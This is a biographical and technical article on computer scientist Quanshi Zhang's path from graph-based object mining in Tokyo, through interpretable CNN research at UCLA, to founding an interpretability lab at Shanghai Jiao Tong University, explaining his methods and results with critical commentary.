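# Zhang Quanshi's path to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the founding of his interpretability lab

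## Peking and Tokyo, 2005 to 2014: finding objects in unlabelled images

Zhang Quanshi, who publishes as Quanshi Zhang, is a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He leads a group that works on interpretability, or explainable AI, which is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. The group tries to make that study mathematically rigorous, with defined quantities and proofs. Zhang came to the subject from computer vision. In his 2014 doctoral thesis at the University of Tokyo, *Object-level visual mining*, he set out to find everyday objects in cluttered photographs with almost no human labelling, using a method he built without neural networks.

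### Neural networks and the black box

A deep neural network is a model of many layers of simple computations that learns its numerical settings from data. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by settings called weights, adds further settings called biases, and puts each result through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In notation close to that of *Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator* (2026), layer l computes

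hₗ = σ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

where W holds the weights, b the biases, σ is the simple function and h₀ is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The last layer gives the output, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog". During training, a program runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time, so that the scores move towards the right answers.

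Neural networks for images usually have convolutional layers, which contain small learned pattern detectors called filters. Each filter slides across the image and produces a number at every position, large where the patch under it resembles the filter's pattern and small elsewhere. Filters in the first layer work on pixels, while those in later layers work on the responses of earlier filters and can therefore detect larger and more complicated patterns.

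Anyone who has the file can read every weight in it, but there may be millions of them, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the network called a picture a cat. This is why a network is called a "black box". It matters because a network can be right for a bad reason. One that seems to recognise cows may be responding to grass, and a high score on photographs of cows in fields would not reveal it. Zhang used the same term for the knowledge inside a network in the abstract of a talk, printed in VALSE's *20190116-03 可解释性AI专题* (2019), an announcement from a Chinese seminar series on computer vision. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) still begin from the idea of a black box in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*.

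### From laser scans to "visual mining"

According to the curriculum vitae at the end of his thesis, Zhang entered Peking University in 2005, studied in its School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science, and received a Bachelor of Science in 2009. He then went to the University of Tokyo, where he received a Master of Engineering in 2011 and finished his doctorate in 2014. Both Tokyo degrees are from the Department of Civil Engineering. He did his doctoral work at the Center for Spatial Information Science under Ryosuke Shibasaki.

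In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Zhang describes taking about three years to arrive at its topic, which he named "visual mining". He moved from robotics into computer vision and machine learning, and tried intelligent vehicles, 3D point clouds, pedestrian detection, pose estimation, motion capture and object recognition along the way. His publication list fits this account. It begins in 2009 with a paper on classifying moving objects from laser scans, and the papers on which the thesis is based date from 2013 and 2014.

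Zhang decided to work on reducing the labour of labelling images. To teach a program to find bicycles, people normally collected pictures, marked the bicycle in each one, and trained a model on the result, then repeated the process for other categories, such as buckets. Zhang wanted to skip most of this and extract the model of a category from casually taken pictures, in which nobody had marked "what is where". In such pictures the object is often small and can be anywhere in the frame, at any angle and any distance. Objects in the same category may also look different, as when two drink boxes have quite different printing. Many existing methods for discovering objects relied on repeated texture, which is of little help with drink boxes, so Zhang looked for repeated structure instead.

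### Pictures as graphs

His tool was the attributed relational graph, which describes a picture as parts (nodes) and relations between parts (edges), each with measured features. In the main experiments, a node is a short straight piece of an object's outline. Its features include a summary of the directions of the brightness changes around its two ends. An edge joins each pair of nodes and records, for example, the angle and distance between the two lines. A whole photograph becomes a large graph, and a laptop in the photograph is a small graph within it. A model of laptops in general is a small template that resembles many such laptop graphs.

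To find the laptop, the program has to match the template to the photograph. It assigns each template node s to some node xₛ in the photograph, or to "none" if the part seems to be missing, and it looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty:

E(x) = Σ Pₛ(xₛ) + Σ Qₛₜ(xₛ, xₜ)

P is the node penalty, a weighted sum of squared differences between the features of the template node and those of the node it is matched to. Q is the corresponding penalty for an edge, and the second sum runs over pairs of nodes. Choosing "none" adds a fixed penalty, and putting two template nodes on the same spot adds an infinite one. The edges matter because many line segments look alike, while sets of four at the right angles and distances are much rarer. They also make the problem hard, because the best place for one node depends on where all the others go. This is a quadratic assignment problem, and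 Zhang used an existing optimisation algorithm to solve it.

### The soft attributed pattern

So far this assumes that a good template exists. The thesis is mostly about how to get one, and Zhang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Attributed Graph Mining and Matching*, published the same method as a conference paper. They call the thing they want a soft attributed pattern. A template counts as one, for a given set of pictures, if it meets three conditions:

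- In each picture, the template sits where its total penalty is lowest.
- The template's features are those that minimise the total penalty over all these matches. With squared differences, that makes each feature the average of the features it matched.
- For every node, the penalty that involves this node (its own, plus those of its edges), averaged over all the pictures, is no higher than a threshold τ.

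The threshold makes the pattern "soft" because a part may vary from picture to picture as long as it does not vary too much on average. Earlier methods for finding common subgraphs mostly needed distinct labels that either matched or did not. The aim is to find the qualifying template with the most nodes.

Suppose τ is 0.4 and there are three pictures. A node with penalties of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 averages 0.3, so it stays. A node with penalties of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 averages 0.6. The program deletes this node if no other has a higher average, even though it matched well in one picture. If τ were 0.25, as in the experiment described below, even the first node would be over the limit.

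The program finds the pattern by repeating four steps. It matches the current template to every picture, then resets the template's features to the averages of what they matched. Next it deletes the node with the highest average penalty if that penalty exceeds τ. Finally it looks for a part that the template lacks, and adds it as a new node if its average penalty would not exceed τ.

The last step is the clever one. To find the missing part in each picture, the program would need to know what the part looks like, and to know what it looks like, it would need to have found it. Zhang's way out is a piece of algebra. For N numbers f₁ to f_N with average m,

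Σ (fₖ − m)² = (1/N) Σ (fₖ − fₗ)²

where the right-hand sum counts each pair once. Take 1, 2 and 6, whose average is 3. The squared distances from the average are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. The squared differences between pairs are 1, 25 and 16, which add up to 42, and a third of that is again 14. The average has dropped out of the right-hand side. Since the new node's features would simply be averages, the program can do without them. It picks one unused part from each picture so that the chosen parts resemble each other and stand in similar relations to the parts already matched. This is another quadratic assignment problem, and the same algorithm handles it.

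The method involves some approximation. Its derivation assumes that the new part is visible in every picture. The loop is greedy, adding or removing one node at a time, so it is not guaranteed to find the largest possible pattern.

The images are not entirely unlabelled, because a person still marks one object per category to start the process. When Zhang and colleagues call the method unsupervised, they mean that nobody marks which part of one picture corresponds to which part of another. They concede that matching is reliable only if it starts from roughly the right area. Marking one object is far less work than marking hundreds, and the mark can be crude. In a chapter on animals, Zhang marked three points on a cheetah in the first frame of a video, and the template grew until it covered the whole body.

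### How well it worked

The main test in Zhang's second chapter used pictures he had collected with a Kinect, a camera that records depth as well as colour. The full set holds about 1,200 objects in ten categories, and he used the seven largest categories. Each picture in turn supplied the one marked object, and he used two thirds of the remaining pictures for training and one third for testing. The score is the average matching rate, the percentage of template nodes that land on the object.

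He compared seven rivals. One was the marked object used as a template with no training. Four were variants of an earlier method by Marius Leordeanu and colleagues, which learns how much weight each feature deserves. Another kept the averaging step of his own loop but never changed the set of nodes. The last was his previous method, from Zhang, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Graph Matching*, which can delete nodes but cannot add any. With depth images and τ at 0.25, the rates in per cent were:

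| Category | No training | Averaging only | Deletes, never adds (2013) | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook PC | 69.00 | 89.05 | 72.23 | 99.06 |
| Drink box | 75.25 | 85.97 | 85.84 | 98.74 |
| Basket | 57.97 | 75.61 | 88.65 | 98.57 |
| Bucket | 75.33 | 84.95 | 86.91 | 96.76 |
| Sprayer | 72.65 | 90.85 | 84.69 | 93.62 |
| Dustpan | 83.96 | 95.31 | 95.47 | 96.65 |
| Bicycle | 77.78 | 94.82 | 91.05 | 97.69 |

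None of the four variants of Leordeanu's method exceeded 89.33% in any category. On colour images without depth, the full method again had the highest rates in all seven categories, from 72.91% to 99.01%, though for notebook PCs it beat plain averaging by less than one percentage point.

The measure may favour a method that can discard its difficult nodes, and most of the comparisons don't rule this out. Zhang controlled for it in one case by making the 2013 method produce templates with the same number of nodes as the new one. The 2013 method still did worse every time, which is decent evidence that finding missing parts helps. The measure also appears, as defined, to count any node that lands on the object, so a handlebar matched to a wheel would pass. The experiment supports Zhang's method as an advance in graph matching, but he did not compare it with a neural network, the approach that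 was then taking over computer vision.

Zhang also used the mined patterns for other tasks. The most developed method estimates the 3D shape of an object from a single ordinary photograph, and Zhang, Song and colleagues also published it separately in *When 3D Reconstruction Meets Ubiquitous RGB-D Images*. The program first uses the mined pattern to locate four key parts of the object. Each of the six pairs of parts defines a small coordinate system, in which a linear formula learned from depth images predicts where a given pixel lies in space. The program then takes a weighted average of the six predictions. Tested on notebook PCs, drink boxes, sprayers and dustpans, the method gave smaller errors and smoother surfaces than copying the shape of a stored example. It failed on some objects where the first step had put the parts in the wrong place.

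### Deep learning, seen from 2014

By the time Zhang submitted the thesis, deep learning was, in his words, "a new and hot direction", and he explains in the introduction why he did not follow it. He thought it mainly learned features that represent a whole image or a typical kind of scene, and did not extract knowledge of particular small objects in large unlabelled pictures. Image recognition, then one of its main applications, attached a set of tags to a picture. Zhang considered a tag much less informative than an account of where the object is, where its boundaries run and how its parts fit together.

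Zhang's complaint here is about detail, not about whether anyone can tell what a network has learned, and it would be a stretch to read his later programme back into the thesis. Still, people can inspect the kind of knowledge he wanted. Each node of a mined pattern is a visible piece of a bucket or a bicycle, so anyone can look at the template and see what it contains. He called the collection of such patterns a visual dictionary, and suggested that "object-level symbolism" built on it could be regarded as "the first step for high-level artificial intelligence of computer vision".

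Zhang acknowledged that the outline-based models coped badly with heavily hidden objects and irregular shapes. He said the approach's biggest limitation was that it works only on problems that someone can write down as attributed relational graphs. In 2014 he planned to improve the theory and apply it more widely. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2015) did some of this in *Mining And-Or Graphs for Graph Matching and Object Discovery* by mining patterns with a hierarchy of parts. While there, Zhang also began to extract graphs of object parts from trained neural networks.

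## UCLA, 2014 to 2018: describing what an image network has learned

Zhang moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as a postdoctoral associate in 2014, according to the biography printed with *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018). He worked there with Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had been publishing on And-Or graphs since at least 2011. An And-Or graph breaks an object into parts and lists alternatives for them. An AND node stands for something made up of all its children, such as a bicycle with a frame, two wheels and handlebars. An OR node stands for a choice between its children, such as straight or dropped handlebars. Choosing one child at every OR node describes a particular bicycle in a picture.

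The attributed relational graphs in Zhang's thesis had no such choices built in, but they too described an object by its parts and the relations between them. The bigger change at UCLA was that he looked for the parts in the responses of neural networks that had already learned to recognise objects, rather than in the photographs themselves, as he had in Tokyo.

The US government paid for at least some of this work. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant, an Office of Naval Research project, and an award from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper's later journal version and a survey of the field, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), list the same three funders.

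### What they hoped to gain

Zhang and Zhu's survey gives two kinds of reason for wanting to see inside a network, one of which is trust. They describe a network that judged whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, and relied partly on the eyes. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, barely changed the score. Presumably lipstick and eye makeup often appeared together in the training pictures.

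The other reason is practical and, like the thesis, concerns the labour of labelling. Zhang and Zhu hoped that interpretable networks would make it possible to learn from very few labels, correct a network's errors at the level of meaningful parts, and eventually merge many networks into one. They called this approach "middle-to-end" learning because a person works on the middle layers of a network instead of only supplying labelled pictures.

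In an example they already had, a program uses an And-Or graph to look for a part, such as a head, in unlabelled pictures. It then picks out the objects that fit the graph badly, and a person marks the part's location and type. They reported that this method did about as well as Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, or better, with between a sixth and a third as many part labels.

### The explanatory graph

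This work requires knowing which pieces of the network correspond to which parts of an object, but a filter does not always match a single part. A filter's activation map, the grid of its responses to one picture, may peak at a horse's head, its neck and a patch of background. Zhang and colleagues tried to sort these peaks without anyone labelling the parts. They assumed that a peak marks a real part if, across many pictures, other filters respond near it at about the same distance and in the same direction.

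Their explanatory graph has several layers, each corresponding to a convolutional layer of the trained network, and its nodes stand for object-part patterns. Every filter gets a fixed number of nodes. In the graph for VGG-16, a widely used image network, that number is 20 or 40, depending on the layer. The program treats an activation map as a heap of points, with more points where the response is stronger, and fits the heap as a mixture of the filter's nodes:

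P(p) = Σ P(V) · P(p | V)

Here p is a position in the image, and V is either one of the filter's nodes or a "none" node that accounts for noise. P(V) is the same for every V. P(p | V) is the probability of finding node V's part at position p, and it depends on the layer above. The program links V to 15 nodes in that layer. Each link gives an expected position for V, which is the position where the program found the upper node in this image plus the usual displacement between the two nodes. The probability follows a bell curve and is higher the closer p is to these expected positions.

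Suppose a horse's face is usually at (100, 60) and its ear at (90, 40), so the displacement from face to ear is (−10, −20). If the program finds the face at (130, 80) in a new picture, it predicts that the ear is at (120, 60). A peak near that point probably belongs to the ear node, while one at the other end of the picture probably doesn't.

Learning runs from the top layer down. The top layer has nothing above it, so each of its nodes has a usual position in the picture, which is cropped to the animal. In each layer, the program goes through 20 rounds of assigning activations to nodes, shifting the usual positions to fit better, and choosing the links again. This resembles the loop in Zhang's thesis, which also alternated between matching a template and adjusting it, and also had a "none" option.

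To check that a node consistently matched the same object part, Zhang and colleagues measured its "location instability". This is how much the distance between the node and a labelled landmark, such as a bird's head or tail, varied between pictures, as a fraction of the image diagonal. For VGG-16, the average was 0.1398 for raw filters and 0.0638 for graph nodes. The drop is large, but the measure favours the method because the program builds its nodes around stable geometry.

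### Finding heads from three examples

Part localisation was a more useful test. For each animal category, a person drew a box around the head in three pictures, and the program had to find the head in others. The nodes of an explanatory graph have no names, so the researchers added a small And-Or graph on top. Its top node, "head", is a choice between three templates, one per box. Each template collects many nodes of the explanatory graph that tend to appear near the boxed head. In a new picture, each node the program locates indicates where the head should be.

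The score is the normalised distance between the predicted and the true position, so lower is better. These were the averages on three sets of animal pictures:

| Pictures | Explanatory graph | Best outside rival | Authors' earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 0.0862 | 0.2333 | 0.0915 |
| Pascal VOC Part (6 animals) | 0.1765 | 0.244 | 0.1767 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part (30 animals) | 0.1250 | 0.184 | 0.1344 |

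The explanatory graph's error was 63% lower than that of the best outside method on the birds, and 28% and 32% lower on the other two sets. The best outside method on the birds located parts by picking out existing filters of a network. On the other two sets, it was a simple linear classifier applied to network features of candidate patches. However, five of the nine outside methods found cows' heads in the Pascal pictures more accurately than the explanatory graph did.

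The last column compares the new method with an earlier one that also built an And-Or graph on a network's internal patterns, but used part labels to choose them. The new method improved on it by at most 7%, and by almost nothing on the Pascal pictures. Most of the advantage over other groups' methods therefore seems to come from combining the And-Or graph with the network patterns. The explanatory graph added the ability to find equally good patterns before anyone had labelled a part.

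Before the program learned to find heads from three pictures, the authors had trained the network on many pictures with boxes around whole animals. They gave the competing methods the same boxes.

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counts a predicted box only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The explanatory graph still had the best average, but its boxes passed in only 20.3% of cases on the Pascal pictures and 39.1% on the ILSVRC ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method estimates the centre of a part and does not seriously try to estimate its size. They also call the graph "just a rough representation" of what the network has learned, and say that textures are still hard to separate out.

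### Training each filter to keep to one part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) trained a network to avoid muddled filters rather than sorting them out afterwards. A network normally learns by reducing a "loss", a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They added a separate loss for each filter in the top convolutional layers. This loss is low when the filter responds to one place on one kind of object.

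The filter loss compares activation maps with templates. For a map of n by n positions there are n² positive templates, one for each place where the part could be. Each has its highest value at that place and falls with distance to a negative floor. With the authors' settings and an 8-by-8 map, the value is τ (a small constant) at the centre, half of τ one step away, zero at two steps and −τ from four steps outwards. One further template is negative everywhere, for pictures in which the part is absent. To score a map x against a template T, the program multiplies them position by position, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability p(x|T). The loss for filter f is then

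Loss_f = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

where X is the set of the filter's activation maps over the training pictures, p(T) is the prior probability of a template, and p(x) is the average of p(x|T) over the templates, weighted by p(T). In words, the loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other.

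If a filter responds all over every picture, its maps fit no position better than another, so p(x|T) is about equal to p(x), and both the logarithm and the loss are near zero. If instead every map fits exactly one template, the ratio of p(x|T) to p(x) is large and the loss is well below zero. With 65 equally likely templates, as for an 8-by-8 map, the loss can fall to −log 65, or about −4.2. Training pushes the filter towards producing maps that each fit one template.

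Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant and two penalties, one for uncertainty about whether the picture contains the filter's category and the other for uncertainty about where the part is. The program assigns each filter to the category whose pictures activate it most. The part a filter detects emerges during training without anyone specifying it, and is very often a head. The network also finds the strongest response in each map and uses a mask to suppress everything far from it.

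To measure the result, Zhang and his co-authors took the top 0.5% of each filter's responses and checked whether the regions they covered overlapped with a labelled part. A filter's interpretability score is the share of pictures in which it overlaps sufficiently with its best-matching part. The table gives the average scores for networks trained on one animal at a time, along with classification accuracy, all on the Pascal pictures. Each cell shows the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second.

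| Network | Interpretability score | Accuracy, one animal against the rest (%) | Accuracy, six animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.40 → 93.93 | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.82 → 94.17 | 81.93 → 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.74 → 95.47 | 78.15 → 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.66 → 95.39 | 89.71 → 91.60 |

The scores rose for all four networks, although the sheep score for VGG-S fell from 0.287 to 0.251. The accuracy results were more mixed. When the task was to tell one animal from everything else, the interpretable network did worse in all twelve comparisons across the three sets of pictures, by 0.24 to 3.27 percentage points. The largest drop, for VGG-16 on the Pascal pictures, more than tripled the error rate, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

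The interpretable networks did better in all eight comparisons that involved telling several animals apart. The authors suggest that sorting out the filters early made later learning easier. The interpretable networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which could also explain the result.

### An explainer, and a transplant

Changing a network can reduce its accuracy and leaves the original network unexplained. In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) therefore kept the original network (the "performer") unchanged and trained a second one, the "explainer". The explainer takes in the performer's middle-layer responses and splits them between two tracks. One has filters with the part loss just described, and the other has ordinary filters for whatever does not fit. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to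 Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)* (2019), the ordinary track reduces the risk of mistaking textures or noise for parts. The explainer mixes the two tracks with weights p and 1 − p and tries to reconstruct the performer's later responses. For the VGG networks, p was roughly 0.8 to 0.96, which Zhang and his colleagues interpreted as the share of the signal that comes from parts. But the training objective rewards a high p, so this is not a neutral measurement. The better evidence is that feeding the reconstructed responses back into VGG-16 raised its error in telling six animals apart only from 2.03% to 2.17%, which suggests that little information was lost.

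*Network Transplanting*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), pursued the survey's goal of merging networks. They divide networks into a lower module that extracts the features of one category, such as cats, and an upper module that performs a task such as classification. To join a cat module to an upper module trained on dogs, they keep both fixed and train only a small adapter between them, so that training doesn't damage what the modules have already learned. The adapter learns to make the output respond to changes in the cat features as it did in the original cat network. In a toy test that inserted a one-layer adapter into an already trained network, the method had an average error of 1.75% with no training pictures, against 9.79% for ordinary training of the adapter with 100. With a three-layer adapter and no pictures, the error was 49.9%, no better than guessing. Real transplants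 onto the dog module were harder. With 100 pictures, the method's error was 7.09%, against 15.72% for ordinary training, but with ten pictures the two were almost equal, at 38.66% and 39.31%.

### From parts to decisions

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a later journal paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), states that the part loss assumes one target object per picture. In a street full of cars, a wheel filter ought to respond in many places, but the loss would penalise this and the mask would remove most of the responses. The method also assumes that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need different filters. In the 2017 paper, Zhang and his colleagues planned new filters for shared parts and for textures. A filter's part may also have no name, such as a piece of an ear or the joint between two parts. A person still has to look at the pictures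 and decide what the filter detects.

This method and the explanatory graph share a deeper limit. Both offer semantic explanations, which describe a network in terms of concepts that people recognise, and this kind of explanation later drew criticism. Even when every filter is perfectly readable, nobody may understand how the network combines them. Knowing that one filter detects heads and another detects legs does not explain how the remaining layers turn those responses into the answer "horse".

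*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tree that sorts a network's predictions into "decision modes", common ways in which the network uses object parts. Modes near the top of the tree are coarse and cover many pictures, and those further down are more specific. For a given picture, the program follows a path down the tree and reports which parts activated which filters and how much each contributed to the score. This was an advance on showing only what a network detects, because it also describes how the network uses what it detects. The tree is an approximation, however, and in the journal paper on interpretable networks Zhang and colleagues say that it "roughly represented the rationale" of each prediction. Contribution scores also credit parts one at a time, so they do not show, for example, whether the head mattered only because the legs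 were visible too.

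## Shanghai, 2018 to 2020: founding the group and turning to measurement

Zhang took the programme of semantic explanation with him when he left Los Angeles for Shanghai in 2018. Within two years his new group was publishing a different kind of work, which defined quantities and measured them in trained networks.

### A post at the John Hopcroft Center

The John Hopcroft Center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is named after its director, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. According to MIT CSAIL's *Introduction to John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science*, the center was founded in January 2017, works on fundamental problems in computer science, and was recruiting for several tenure-track posts. Zhang took one of these as an associate professor. The month he started is uncertain, but his name first appears in a newsletter from the John Hopcroft Center (2018), among the staff who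 attended a computing conference in Hangzhou on 25 October 2018.

The group has no clear founding date either. The center's newsletters and Zhang's biographies do not mention one or give a reason for the move. By January 2019 the seminar series VALSE was introducing him as "leading a group for explainable AI". On 12 January he chaired a forum on the subject at the center, with six talks and more than 30 participants from universities, companies and research institutes. One of the institutes, according to the John Hopcroft Center's *JHC 简讯* (2019), was Microsoft Research Asia, which soon became a collaborator.

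Later that month the AAAI conference in Honolulu hosted a workshop on network interpretability, which Zhang organised with Lixin Fan and Bolei Zhou. The workshop's list of papers (AAAI, 2019) has 25 entries. Two are short versions of Zhang's UCLA work on the explainer network and on transplanting. Fan and Zhou each co-authored one of the 25 papers.

Zhang had graduate students by the summer of 2019, when he and several colleagues took their students to work in a technology park in Hangzhou. Chaoyu Guan and Runjin Chen were among his first co-authors in Shanghai. Hao Zhang, who entered as a master's student in 2020, was one of his students, according to a John Hopcroft Center newsletter (2021).

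In June 2019, Zhang was one of ten young scholars at the university to receive funding from a scheme it runs with the local district. In August, the John Hopcroft Center (2019) announced that he had won a youth grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China for a project on the interpretability of features in the middle layers of neural networks. The grant is weak evidence of how the field regarded his ideas, since 12 of the center's 13 eligible staff had received funding from the foundation by then.

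The group now calls itself the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. It uses that name on its GitHub page, which lists software for papers from 2023 and 2024, but there is no dated announcement of the change. The early descriptions mention only explainable AI. On his John Hopcroft Center staff page, *Quanshi Zhang*, he described the aim as turning a network's black-box knowledge into "a hierarchical and semantically interpretable model", without mentioning theory.

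### "A science or a technology?"

Zhang's talk for VALSE on 16 January 2019 is the closest thing the group had to a first programme. In the slides, titled *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang asked whether deep learning was a science or a technology, and added "Alchemy?" underneath. He wanted explanations that people could act on. In one of his examples, a car has crashed and its network lists what each filter detected before the accident. A person notices that one filter mistook a river for a road, and can then repair that fault.

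Most of the talk went over the explanatory graph, the interpretable filters, the explainer and network transplanting, but Zhang also introduced a numerical target. He objected that existing ways of visualising networks showed only the most conspicuous information, and said the key problem was to explain most of a network's information, "e.g. 70%--90%". In his example, 83% of the information represents object parts, 7% represents textures, and the remaining 10% has no interpretation.

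He did not think anyone would reach 100%, because a deep network is a piecewise linear model. If its simple function replaces negative numbers with zero, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the whole network is one linear formula as long as no unit switches. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 10³⁰. Many of these never occur, but a complete description could be an enormous list of formulas that don't resemble a wheel or a head. This is a good argument against expecting every formula to have a name, though it doesn't establish that the unexplained share is 10% rather than 60%.

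The percentage for the same network could also vary with the explainer, because the slides used the explainer's weight p as the "ratio of interpretable information". One of the questions for the panel after the talk was how to measure interpretability scientifically and how to judge whether an explanation is objective and reliable. In his next papers, Zhang tried to answer the part about measurement.

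### How much of each word a layer keeps

The first attempt, on language, was *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a study of how much information about each input word survives in a given layer of a network. Zhang was a co-author, and three of the others, including Guan, worked at Microsoft Research Asia.

A language network represents each word as a list of numbers. The method adds random noise to that list and checks whether the layer's features change. The more noise it takes to change them, the less information about the word the layer has kept.

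The program looks for the largest amounts of noise that leave the features nearly as they were. In simplified notation, it minimises

L = E‖Φ(x + ε) − Φ(x)‖² / v − λ Σ Hᵢ

Here x is the sentence, Φ(x) is the layer's features, and ε is bell-curve noise whose size σᵢ can differ for each word. E is the average over many draws of the noise, and v is the usual variance of the features. Hᵢ is the entropy of the noise on word i, a measure of uncertainty that equals K log σᵢ plus a constant, where K is how many numbers represent each word. The first term penalises changes in the features, the second rewards noise, and λ sets the balance between them. A high Hᵢ at the end of the optimisation means the layer has lost most of the information about word i.

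A toy layer takes two words, a and b, each a single number, and computes one feature, 4a + b. The average squared change in the feature is 16σₐ² + σ_b². With v = 1 and λ = 2, the total penalty is lowest when σₐ is 0.25 and σ_b is 1. The noise on b is then four times as large as the noise on a, so the entropy for b is higher by log 4, about 1.39. If the feature didn't depend on b, the noise on b could grow without limit.

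This measure has an advantage over scores based on how steeply the features respond to an input. Such a score becomes ten times larger if someone multiplies all the layer's numbers by ten, even though the layer still holds the same information. Dividing by v removes this effect. Because the noise always goes into the input words, the result is in the same unit across layers and networks. Guan and colleagues say that their explanations are consistent across layers and models for this kind of reason. They used the measure to explain the performance of four widely used models on three benchmark datasets.

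The title of Zhang's 机器之心 column about the paper, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模(一篇icml)*, describes interpretability as moving "from empiricism to mathematical modelling". That is a fair description of the measure, because nobody has to look at pictures and decide what a filter detects, and two researchers using the same settings should get the same number. But researchers still have to choose the settings, and a repeatable result doesn't prove that they are measuring the right thing. Gaussian noise turns a word into a list of numbers that may not correspond to any word, and a different kind of noise or a different λ would give different entropies.

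### What one network knows of another

The second measure compares networks. Two networks trained for the same task usually start from different random weights, so their features do not match number for number even if they have learned much the same things. Zhang's paper *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* therefore treats knowledge as shared if the features of one network can be used to reconstruct those of the other. In December 2019 the John Hopcroft Center (2019) reported that the ICLR conference had accepted the paper.

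Call the networks A and B. The method trains a small extra network to predict B's features from A's, and splits B's features into

x_B = x⁽⁰⁾ + x⁽¹⁾ + … + x⁽ᴷ⁾ + x^Δ

where x⁽⁰⁾ is what a linear formula can recover from A, x⁽¹⁾ is what takes one nonlinear step, and so on. The last part, x^Δ, is what the extra network cannot recover.

Suppose A's features are two numbers, a and b, while B's are a + b, the absolute value of a, and an unrelated number c. A linear formula recovers a + b from A's features. Recovering the absolute value takes one nonlinear step, replacing negatives with zero, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). A's features carry no information about c, so it stays in the remainder.

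The remainder is useful for diagnosis. If A is a strong network and B a weak one, a feature of B that A cannot reproduce may be unreliable, while a feature of A that B cannot reproduce indicates something B has missed. Zhang and his co-authors also used the method to study network compression, and they improved some trained networks by keeping only the consistent part of their features. This practical gain matters as evidence because it does not depend on accepting their definition of knowledge.

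Consistency still doesn't guarantee correctness, since two networks that both recognise cows by the grass would agree very well. The split also depends on the extra network, because a larger one, or one trained for longer, might recover something left in the remainder.

### Counting knowledge points

The third paper used the noise method again, this time to quantify the knowledge in a network. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists it among Zhang's publications as *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, from the CVPR conference in June 2020. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a trained "teacher" network instead of learning only from labelled examples. This often works better than ordinary training, and the paper tried to explain why.

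For each small region i of an image, the program finds the entropy Hᵢ as before, by seeing how much noise the region can take. It then compares this with the average entropy of the background. The region counts as a knowledge point (the conference paper says "visual concept") if

H_background − Hᵢ > b

for a chosen threshold b. In words, the layer has kept clearly more information about this region than it typically keeps about the background. Points on the object are presumably useful for classifying it, while points on the background probably are not, so the share that falls on the object indicates the quality of what the network has learned.

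The paper tested three hypotheses by comparing student networks with networks trained on the raw data. The first was that distillation makes a network learn more knowledge points. The second was that a student learns its points at about the same time, while an ordinary network learns them one after another. The third was that a student learns more directly, dropping fewer points that it had learned early on. The experiments supported all three.

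The reliability of the counts depends partly on the threshold b. Suppose the background averages 2.0, three regions on a bird have entropies of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and one patch of sky has 1.3. With b at 0.5, there are three knowledge points, two of them on the bird. With b at 0.75, only the first region qualifies, and the share on the bird rises from two thirds to 100%. Comparing two networks at the same threshold, as the paper did, reduces the problem, so its claims about which network learned more are safer than any single count. The counts also weight every point on the object equally, so a bird's beak and a blank stretch of wing each add one, even if only the beak distinguishes the species from similar ones.

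None of the three measures identifies the combinations of inputs that drive an output. A layer may keep both words of "not bad" in full, and the entropies could be the same whether the network treats the phrase as mild praise or as two separate signs of a bad review. Xiting Wang, one of the co-authors from Microsoft, later worked on part of this problem without Zhang. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the information measure to relationships between words, including how words form phrases inside a network. Zhang's group approached the problem through game theory, a field that had studied for decades how to credit players for what they achieve only together.

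## The stated aim and the work done to meet it, 2020 to 2026

The group's aim is clearest in Zhang's slides for a tutorial at IJCAI 2020, *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science* (Zhang, 2020). He divided research on explainable AI (XAI) into semantic and mathematical explanations, and thought both were weak. He had worked on semantic explanations at UCLA. Mathematical explanations use defined quantities and proofs to account for what a network can represent and why training methods work.

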